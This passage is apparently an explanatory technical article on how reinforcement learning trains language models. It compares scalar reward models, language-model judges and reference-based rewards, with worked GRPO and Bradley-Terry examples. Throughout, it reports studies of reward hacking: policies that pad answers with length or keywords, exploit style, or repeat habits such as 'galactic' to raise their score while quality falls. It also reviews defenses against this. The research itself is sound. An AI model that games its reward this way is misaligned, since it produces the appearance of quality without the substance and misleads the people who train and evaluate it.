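# Reward models and reference-based rewards for open-ended text: quality, cost and reward hacking compared

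## How a score trains a language model, and where the score can come from

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, something outside the model gives the attempt a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models usually apply this method late, after a model has learned to predict text and imitate good answers. The model can learn without a worked solution to copy, but every attempt needs a score. For open-ended writing, such as explanations, advice, summaries and stories, it is far from obvious where that score should come from.

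Developers can score a model's response in three main ways. They can use a reward model trained on people's preferences, have a language model judge the response, or compare it with a good answer that a person or a stronger model wrote beforehand. Most controlled comparisons of the three methods date from 2025 and 2026 and train small models, of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far their findings apply to the largest models.

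### The training loop

The model in training is the *policy*, and each answer it produces during training is a *response* (many papers say "rollout"). One round of training goes like this:

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts.
2. The policy writes one or more responses to each prompt. It picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its own probabilities, so two responses to the same prompt usually differ.
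3. A scorer assigns each response a number.
4. An optimizer changes the policy's weights so that the tokens of better responses become more probable and the tokens of worse ones less probable.
5. The next round starts from the changed policy.

The training can be small in scale. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts in 60 such rounds, which took about three hours on eight graphics processors.

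Step 4 depends on what "better" means. A score of 0.6 is good news on a hard prompt and bad news on an easy one, so the optimizer needs a baseline. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the score that the policy can expect, and this network is typically about as large as the policy itself. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and takes the group's average score as the baseline. With scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, response $i$ receives the *advantage*

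$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token in that response gets the same advantage. For token $t$ of response $i$, the optimizer then computes

$$J_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}$$

It averages $J_{i,t}$ over the tokens of each response, then over the group and the prompts, and changes the policy's weights to increase the result. $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the policy now gives token $t$ divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the response. The last term, $\beta D_{i,t}$, is the KL penalty, discussed below.

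### One update, worked through

Suppose the policy writes four responses to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" and the scorer marks them 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The average is 0.5, so the first response deviates from it by +0.3 and each of the others by −0.1. The squared deviations sum to 0.12. Dividing by the number of responses, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does, gives a standard deviation of √(0.12/4) ≈ 0.173. Each deviation is then divided by the standard deviation, which gives an advantage of +1.73 for the first response and −0.58 for each of the others.

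The optimizer now raises the probability of every token in the first response and lowers that of the tokens in the others. Suppose the first response contains the word "scatter", which had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the value Yin and colleagues used with PPO, the clipping term removes any incentive to push that probability past 0.12 using this batch. Clipping matters only when the optimizer takes several steps on the same responses. *DeepSeekMath* took a single step per batch, with 64 responses to each question, so $\rho$ was still 1 at that step.

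Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it discards the size of the gap between scores and keeps only their relative spacing within the group. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 give the same advantages as the scores above, +1.73 and −0.58, and so do scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the algorithm's biases, since prompts on which the responses barely differ in correctness get larger advantages. This matters for open-ended text because, with a scorer that returns fine-grained numbers, a trivial difference between four nearly equal answers can move the policy as much as a real one. Only an exact tie has no effect, because all four deviations are then zero. The standard deviation is also zero in that case, so implementations such as *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing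 by zero.

### The KL penalty

Nothing so far stops the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. The usual restraint is a penalty on distance from the *starting model*, a frozen copy of the policy that the trainers set aside before reinforcement learning. (Papers call it the reference model, which has nothing to do with a reference answer.) The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard quantity for how much one probability distribution differs from another. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it token by token as

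$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities that the starting model and the current policy give to the token. If they agree, the term is zero. If the policy has doubled a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.20, the term is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19, and *DeepSeekMath*'s coefficient of $\beta = 0.04$ turns that into a penalty of about 0.008. Beside an advantage of 1.73 this is a light pull.

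*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, gives the original reason for the penalty in this setting, which is to limit over-optimization of the reward model. Their version subtracts the penalty from the score at each token, whereas GRPO puts it directly into the objective. Many recent runs leave it out. *AgentMath* omits it to let the policy explore, *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) omits it for simplicity and to save memory, and Yin and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero even in their runs with a reward model. Two experiments that both report "GRPO" may therefore differ in how strongly they penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point.

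### What fills the place of the score

The loop works with any function that turns a prompt and a response into a number. Two ways of producing that number dominate current practice. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and a network learns to predict their choices. The network's output $r_\phi(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$ is the score. RLHF goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, and Ouyang and colleagues applied it to instruction-following language models.

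The second is training on checkable answers, common in mathematics. A *final-answer verifier* extracts the short answer from the end of the response and compares it with the known one:

$$r_{\text{ver}}(x,y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the final answer in } y \text{ is equivalent to the known answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When only the final answer counts, the working can take any route. "Why is the sky blue?" has no single final answer to check, because a sentence for a child and a page on Rayleigh scattering can both be good answers and may share almost no wording. The quality of a response also depends on more than one part of it. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harmful request, to which a good reply should explain the risk, refuse, cite the relevant rule and suggest something safer.

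People who build evaluations ran into this problem before people who build rewards. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) considered it extremely hard to write a rule-based program to grade answers to open-ended questions, and they considered traditional measures of word overlap with a reference answer ineffective. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) noted that it is difficult to collect references varied enough to cover all the valid outputs. Reference-based rewards have to overcome both the weakness of word-overlap measures and the difficulty of collecting varied references.

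### Three sources of a score

The three sources differ in what they require before training starts and in what goes into the scorer when a response arrives.

| Source | Needed beforehand | Input at scoring time |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Many preference pairs (two responses to one prompt, with a record of which is better), and a training run on them | Prompt and response |
| Generative reward model, or judge | A language model capable of assessing the answers, plus instructions and sometimes a rubric (a list of criteria for the prompt) | Prompt, response and instructions |
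| Reference-based reward | A reference answer for each training prompt | Response and reference answer, or checks drawn from that answer; sometimes the prompt too |

A scalar reward model returns only a number, and its training loss pushes the score of the preferred response in each pair above the score of the other. Once trained, it can score responses to prompts that nobody has answered before. A judge gives its verdict as text, and the training program extracts a score from it. Reference-based rewards need a reference answer for every prompt in the training set, but a stronger model can write these in bulk, and Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to do so.

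The last two sources can overlap. Zheng and colleagues describe three ways to use a language model as a judge. It can choose between two answers, grade a single answer, or grade an answer against a reference solution. The third is a reference-based reward in which the language model makes the comparison.

A small example shows what each scorer has to get right. The prompt is again "Why is the sky blue?", and the reference answer is:

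> Air molecules scatter blue light more than red light, so the sky looks blue.

Now take two responses:

> **Response A:** Blue light is scattered by air molecules more than red light.
>
> **Response B:** Air molecules do not scatter blue light more than red light, so the sky looks blue.

Response A correctly paraphrases the reference but omits its closing clause. Response B contains all fourteen words of the reference, in order, plus two that make it false. Denying A credit is a *false negative*, and giving B credit is a *false positive*. GRPO cannot detect either error. If B receives the 0.8 in the group of four above and A receives one of the 0.4s, the update pushes the policy toward the false sentence with an advantage of +1.73.

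### Reward hacking

A single scoring mistake does little harm, but when the scorer keeps making the same mistake, training reinforces whatever triggers it. The result is *reward hacking*, in which the policy's training score rises while the quality it was meant to measure fails to improve or gets worse. This requires no intent, because random sampling produces the triggering behavior by chance and the update makes it more frequent. For example, when Jiang and colleagues rewarded responses for the share of expected keywords they contained, the policy began writing very long answers that included more of those keywords.

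A rising training score looks the same whether the policy is improving or hacking, so telling the two apart takes a second measurement that played no part in the training. For open-ended text, five public benchmarks recur:

- **AlpacaEval 2** has 805 instructions, and a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Its usual metric, the length-controlled win rate, uses a regression to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.
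- **Arena-Hard**, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) present in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, has 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena (a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models), and a language model compares each answer with a baseline model's.
- **MT-Bench**, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics, and a language model typically grades each answer from 1 to 10.
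- **IFEval**, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, has 541 prompts with instructions such as "write in more than 400 words", and a program, with no language model involved, checks whether the answer complies.
- **FollowBench** has 820 samples that test how well a model keeps to constraints at five levels of difficulty, and both rules and a language model do the scoring.

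So four of the five benchmarks rely at least partly on a language model as judge, and such judges have known weaknesses. Dubois and colleagues showed why AlpacaEval needed its length correction. On the original metric, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. The correction narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. If the training score and the benchmark's judge share a bias like this, a policy that exploits it in training will also score higher on the benchmark. IFEval doesn't have this problem, but it measures only what a program can check, such as format and word count, so an answer can pass and still be factually wrong.

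Papers also use different judges. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, while Yin and colleagues used Qwen2-72B-Instruct and then rescored three of their models with Gemini 3.8 Flash. One of those models had an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 61.2% with Qwen as the judge and 21.9% with Gemini. The three models ranked in the same order under both judges on that benchmark, but win rates from papers with different judges are not directly comparable.

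## Scalar reward models trained on human preferences

Developers build a scalar reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model and training the network on preference pairs. Because the model scores answers without a reference answer, it can only detect qualities that its weights already encode when policy training starts.

### From choices to a number

Human comparisons of two responses are easier to use than grades because people differ in what they expect of a 3 or a 4 on a five-point scale (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025, *RLBFF*). Each comparison consists of a prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$.

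A language model normally ends in a layer that converts its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, describe the usual change. They remove that layer, feed in the prompt followed by the response, and take the vector $f(x,y)$ that the last remaining layer produces. A single column of weights $w$ then reduces the vector to one number:

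$$r(x,y) = w^\top f(x,y)$$

At first this number means nothing. Training ties it to the human choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice people actually made:

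$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 2 and the rejected one 1. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that people prefer the first response with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is 0.31. If people had chosen the other response, the model would have given their choice a probability of only 0.27, and the loss would be 1.31. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the probability the model gave to people's choice, so the gradient is almost three times as large when the model ranks the pair wrongly (0.73 against 0.27). A pair with a gap of 5 in the right direction barely changes the weights.

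Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between them. A score of −14.5, an example from Wang and colleagues, can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. This is not a problem for GRPO, because subtracting the group's average score removes any offset shared by all responses to the prompt.

### What the labels can teach about correctness

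The earlier false answer about the sky contained every word of the reference plus a "do not". A reward model can score it lower only if the underlying language model learned the physics in pretraining and the preference data favored accurate answers, so the choice of base model matters. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on several base models. Those built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct, which is strong in mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

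In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested their 8-billion-parameter reward model on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs. On knowledge questions, it picked the right answer 76.6% of the time, compared with 67.5% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its highest effort. On reasoning questions, it scored 75.5% and o3-mini scored 89.8%. One would expect this pattern from a network that must score an answer in a single pass, without space to work through the problem.

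A preference label doesn't record why somebody preferred a response. On some Reddit forums the top-voted comment is the funniest one, as Wang and colleagues observe, while on a mathematics forum it tends to be the correct one. If accurate answers in the data also tend to be long, confident and neatly formatted, the loss falls whether the model learns to reward accuracy, length, confidence or formatting. RM-Bench, another test of reward models, separates correctness from style by varying the style of the right and wrong answers. Liu and colleagues report that an earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork model chose correctly in 88.9% of pairs when style favored the right answer, 71.9% when style was equal, and 42.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing, when style favored the wrong one.

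Scalar reward models typically err by producing false positives, giving credit for features that merely accompany quality. Final-answer verifiers tend to produce false negatives instead, for instance by rejecting "180 minutes" when the known answer is "3 hours".

### The over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the founding experiment at OpenAI on how much damage such errors do once a policy trains against them. Having people judge every stage of every run would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. This *gold evaluator* labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized against the smaller models and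 tracked how the gold score changed.

They optimized with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, and with *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy generates $n$ responses and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights unchanged. For both methods, they measured distance from the starting model as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on $n$ and equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

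In both cases the small model's score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fit the gold score, measured from its starting level:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ determines the initial gain and $\beta$ the loss that eventually exceeds it, and each method has its own values for both. The slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$ for best-of-n and $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$ for reinforcement learning, and each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

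| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak, $d^*$ | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $2d^*$ | $e\,d^* \approx 2.7\,d^*$ |

With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-n peaks at $d = 2$, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and its prediction held when they checked it at $n = 60{,}000$. They caution that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

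Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, while for reinforcement learning a single $\alpha$ fit every size. The table shows the size of this effect. If $\alpha/\beta$ were 4, cutting $\beta$ by a fifth would move the peak 2.7 times as far out and more than double the gold score there. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Training for four passes over the same data did not change the gold score, but using four times as much new data did.

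A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. In these runs, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It affected how far the policy moved during training but did not raise the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

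Gao and colleagues attribute the losses to two mechanisms. The first is that part of any high score is luck, so selecting for the score also selects for noise. Under simple assumptions, this shrinks the gain but cannot reverse it. The downturn probably comes from the second mechanism, which involves responses unlike any in the preference data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model will keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps.

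As with benchmark judges, errors that the gold evaluator shares with the small models don't show up as a loss in this design, and neither do human raters' mistakes. This limitation affects everything built on the design.

Gao and colleagues found no clean scaling law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Using a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they found that the peak gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The fit is excellent, but for the smallest reward model it is statistically indistinguishable from that of $\log M$. Under both formulas, returns diminish quickly. Under $\sqrt{\log M}$, a further 500-fold increase in data, from 300,000 to 150 million comparisons,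 would yield about three-quarters of the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. They tested these findings by selecting and reweighting samples from a fixed model, so the findings still need to be confirmed in policy training.

### Length, the best-known shortcut

Length was the first shortcut that researchers studied closely in language-model training. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) ran PPO with response length as the only reward. According to the summary in *AutoRule* (2025), the resulting policies were comparable to policies trained with a learned reward model. This suggests that much of what those reward models contributed was a preference for longer answers. The evaluations of the time must have favored length as well.

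One remedy is to separate length from quality. ODIN (Lichang Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains one output to track length and another to track quality, and uses only the quality output as the reward. It did poorly when Zhang and colleagues drew the policy's prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data. The gold score rose slightly with best-of-n but fell during PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar result for methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A length correction changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but did not relieve over-optimization and may have made it worse. Length seems to be only one of many features that a policy can exploit, and correcting for it leaves the others exploitable.

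Larger reward models can make this kind of reward hacking less severe. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, while response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

### Better preference data

By 2025, open reward models were no longer improving consistently. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI found that 16 of the top 20 models on the original RewardBench, the standard test, shared a base model or had very similar training data. They kept the Bradley–Terry loss and worked on the data, gathering 40 million preference pairs from public sources and keeping 26 million.

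In the first of their two curation stages, human annotators checked pairs under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and have code executed. They could consult language models but had to make the decision themselves. The team then trained a reward model, looked for human-checked pairs that it got wrong, and pulled up to eight similar pairs for each from the unchecked pool. Language models labeled these, guided by human-labeled examples in the prompt. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

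The second stage needed no people. The best reward model so far scored the remaining tens of millions of pairs, and language models relabeled those where its preference differed from the existing label. Another reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, filtered the pairs further.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks, against 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The ablations explain where the gain came from:

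- Adding 12 million uncurated pairs failed to improve on the model trained on the small starting set.
- About 290,000 curated pairs were enough to pass the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.
- Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points in one round, and human filtering added 2.3.
- Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points. Those who followed the full protocol, with search and other tools, added 3.2.

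In the last result, quick human preferences were of little use, and most of the benefit came from annotators checking outside evidence of what was correct. This is directly relevant to the comparison with reference answers. The annotators checked that evidence only once, when labeling, and the reward model has to generalize from their labels to new prompts.

### Accuracy and the policy it produces

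Those figures measure how often a reward model picks the right response from a fixed set. A policy in training keeps producing new responses, and the ones that matter most are those the reward model overrates. Malik and colleagues examined how well scores on a benchmark, RewardBench 2, predict the results of such training. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%.

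Malik and colleagues tested how well a reward model's benchmark score predicts its usefulness in best-of-n sampling and PPO. Across 113 reward models, the score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses each model picked from 16 candidates. The score was a rough predictor at best for PPO, which the researchers tested by training the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 reward models. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about equal quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they had been trained from a different fine-tuned model than the policy, or on a different mix of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a top reward model's recipe to train one from the same model lineage as their policy, instead of downloading the top model.

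*Nemotron-Cascade* also found that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not reliably lead to a better policy. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), which also compared 17 reward models but trained with GRPO, found that accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality. The paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%, so a test that matches the intended use can be informative, though this result should be confirmed independently. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) attributes the weak link between accuracy and policy quality to the fact that accuracy counts every misranking equally, even though some do no harm to training and a few help. Weighting errors by their harm usually improved the prediction, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

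### Which defenses have held up

**Ensembles** replace one reward model with several. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists the three standard ways to combine their scores: the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If three models score a response 3, 3 and −1, the mean is 1.7, the minimum is −1, and the mean minus half the variance is about −0.1. The minimum and the variance penalty lower the reward when the models disagree. But if all three models overrate long answers and give one a 3, every rule returns 3. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles whose members differ from pretraining onward are more robust than ensembles that differ only in fine-tuning, but some failures remain because every member shares them.

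**Changing how the reward model is trained** has given good results in narrow tests. Zhang and colleagues added a second output to the reward model that predicts separate ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, and trained both outputs on a shared network. The gold score rose under both PPO and best-of-n with 2-billion-parameter models and unfamiliar prompts, even when only the ordinary preference output supplied the reward. Xu, Kang and colleagues (*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, 2025) fine-tuned a reward model to err on the low side and report that a policy could then be trained without a KL penalty and without reward hacking. They tested this on only one summarization dataset.

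**Retraining on new responses** adds the policy's latest output to the preference data, which addresses the cause that Gao and colleagues identified. Under simplifying assumptions, their formula predicts that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would add $0.69\,\beta d$, and going from three to four only $0.29\,\beta d$. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports a similar pattern over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, though a small amount persisted with every method tried, and most methods gained little after the third round. Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives.

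In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token, for 200 steps on clinical counseling and on creative writing. When the reward model was the only source of reward, the policy's reward kept rising while its scores on outside benchmarks fell. Its counseling score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and its writing score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. About 60% of the counseling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Retraining the reward model on the discovered habits did not prevent hacking.

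What worked better was a form of reward shaping, which adjusts the score before it reaches the optimizer. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for suspicious habits among those that the training is reinforcing. It can write one new penalty each time. A smaller language model then checks every response against the current list, and each match costs 0.5 points:

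$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that apply})$$

With these penalties, the policy's scores peaked at 3.92 and 62.1 and ended at 3.80 and 60.5. Even the final scores were higher than the best achieved with the reward model alone. The decline from the peak suggests that the penalties slow reward hacking but do not fully stop it. The method is also more complex than using a scalar reward model alone, because a language model has to read and judge every response.

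## Generative reward models that judge without a reference answer

A generative reward model keeps the output layer that a scalar reward model discards, so it can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and developers can change what it rewards by editing its instructions. On the reasoning questions in JudgeBench, o3-mini, which works this way, was right far more often than the Skywork scalar model. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether reasoning judges also train better policies, and they reached opposite results.

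### Scoring one response at a time

A *pointwise* judge grades each response on its own. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had their judges give an integer from 0 to 9. Whole numbers are awkward for GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of tied scores. Their remedy uses the probabilities that the judge gives to the ten possible scores at the moment it writes one. The reward is the expected score:

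$$r(x,y) = \sum_{s=0}^{9} s \cdot p(s \mid x,y)$$

The probabilities cover only the ten scores and are rescaled to add up to 1. For example, the judge might give the score 7 a probability of 0.6 for two responses, with the remaining 0.4 on 8 for one and on 6 for the other. If the judge wrote a single score for each response, it would most likely write 7 both times, but the expected scores are 7.4 and 6.6.

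The trick probably helps less when the judge reasons first, because the reasoning has usually determined the score before the judge gives it, and one option holds nearly all the probability. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RRC* on a pointwise reasoning judge they had trained. The probability of its final label was below 0.1 in 42% of cases and above 0.9 in 46%.

Pointwise judges can also apply different standards to different responses. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) has the judge write a list of criteria from the prompt alone, then grade every response against it. In tests with Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, the shared list improved accuracy over criteria written separately for each response by 0.3 points on a benchmark with two responses per prompt, 1.0 with four and 1.5 with six. These gains are small, but their growth with the number of responses is promising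 for GRPO, which often compares eight or more at once. Hu and colleagues also chose a scale from 0 to 10 in half-point steps, because scores in steps of 0.1 often didn't fit the evidence the judge had cited.

### Comparing two responses

A *pairwise* judge reads two responses to the same prompt and names the better one. Most public preference data already has this form, so training is simple. The judge learns to write the label of the response that people preferred, with the usual loss for predicting text:

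$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{label of the preferred response} \mid x, y_A, y_B)$$

Unlike a scalar reward model, a generative judge can compare two responses directly. But it may favor whichever comes first, so researchers either shuffle the order or have the judge evaluate both orders.

GRPO needs a number for each response, but a pairwise comparison only shows which of two responses is better. A common solution compares every response with one fixed opponent, such as the policy's own most probable answer, and uses the judge's probability that the response wins as its score. This has the saturation problem just described. It also treats the judge's confidence as a measure of quality, even though a judge can be 99% sure that one response is very slightly better than another.

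Wang and colleagues show how much of a judge's advantage this conversion can lose. They trained a scalar reward model and a pairwise judge, each with 3 billion parameters, on the same human preferences. The judge ranked responses much more accurately, but the policy trained with its probabilities had an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 31.4%, against 30.5% for the policy trained with the scalar model.

### Rewards from rankings

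Ranking-based reward construction (RRC), the method Wang and colleagues propose, ignores the probabilities and counts wins. In its simpler version, the judge compares every pair of responses in the group, and each response earns

$$r(x,y_i) = \alpha \times (\text{number of other responses that } y_i \text{ beats})$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$. The constant cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it matters only if training adds some other reward, such as the point for correct formatting that Wang and colleagues used in some runs.

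Judges' comparisons are noisy, and their verdicts sometimes form a loop. RRC can run each comparison eight times and take the majority verdict. Suppose response A beats B by seven votes to one, B beats C by six to two, and C beats A by five to three. RRC first accepts the most lopsided result, A over B, and then B over C. These already place A above C, so it discards the third result and ranks the responses A, B, C.

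Comparing all pairs among $m$ responses takes $m(m-1)/2$ comparisons, which grows with the square of the group size. Wang and colleagues describe the growth as $m \log m$, which doesn't match their formula. Their other version compares each response with $n$ *anchors*, answers that a fixed model wrote in advance, and rewards it for each anchor it beats. This takes $m \times n$ comparisons, which is fewer than comparing all pairs only when there are fewer than about half as many anchors as responses. The main experiments used eight responses and eight anchors, so the anchor version needed 64 comparisons, while comparing all pairs needed 28.

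Unlike reference answers, anchors don't need to be good, because they only mark positions on a scale. But if they are too weak, every response in a group will eventually beat all of them. The responses will then all get the same reward, and the model will stop learning.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy that reasoned before answering. The reward models also had 8 billion parameters.

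| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 |
| Judge's probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 |

Extra computation doesn't explain the gain. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many judge calls as RRC, and it still reached at most 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.4% for wins within the group. The improvement on MATH-500 is reassuring because those problems have known answers. The comparison uses the best checkpoint from each run, so we can't tell from it whether rewards based on ranking delay reward hacking.

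I would question the claim that the method's win counts reflect how much better one response is than another. In a group of four responses with consistent verdicts, the counts are always 3, 2, 1 and 0, and GRPO turns them into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These values are the same whether the best response is much better than the others or only slightly better.

A full tournament also removes the relative spacing of the scores, which GRPO alone preserves. Using anchors keeps some of this spacing, because two similar responses tend to beat the same anchors and get the same score.

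Win rates within a group also don't show whether the policy is improving. If every comparison has one winner, the average win rate is always one half, however good the responses are. Liu and colleagues used such a reward in some of their runs and had to track progress by comparing the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. Those runs took about six times as long as runs with pointwise scores.

Contrary to Wang and colleagues, Hu and colleagues conclude that judges should learn to score single responses well. They attribute much of the gap between judges' benchmark results and their usefulness in training to the dominance of pairwise judging. Neither paper settles the matter, since Wang and colleagues did not train a policy against a strong pointwise judge of this kind.

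### Answering at once or reasoning first

An *answer-only* judge writes its verdict immediately. Developers usually train it to imitate the correct labels by supervised fine-tuning. A *reasoning* judge writes an analysis first, but preference data rarely includes analyses to imitate. Developers therefore commonly use either reinforcement learning, which rewards the judge when its final verdict matches the label, or distillation, which trains the judge to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning.

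Rewarding a judge only for its verdict can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer, because a judge choosing between two responses is right half the time by guessing. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by rewarding the judge for covering the points that a good critique should make, which a helper model had learned from 12,000 human critiques. This reward reduced the share of correct verdicts that came with an unreliable critique from about 26% to 17%.

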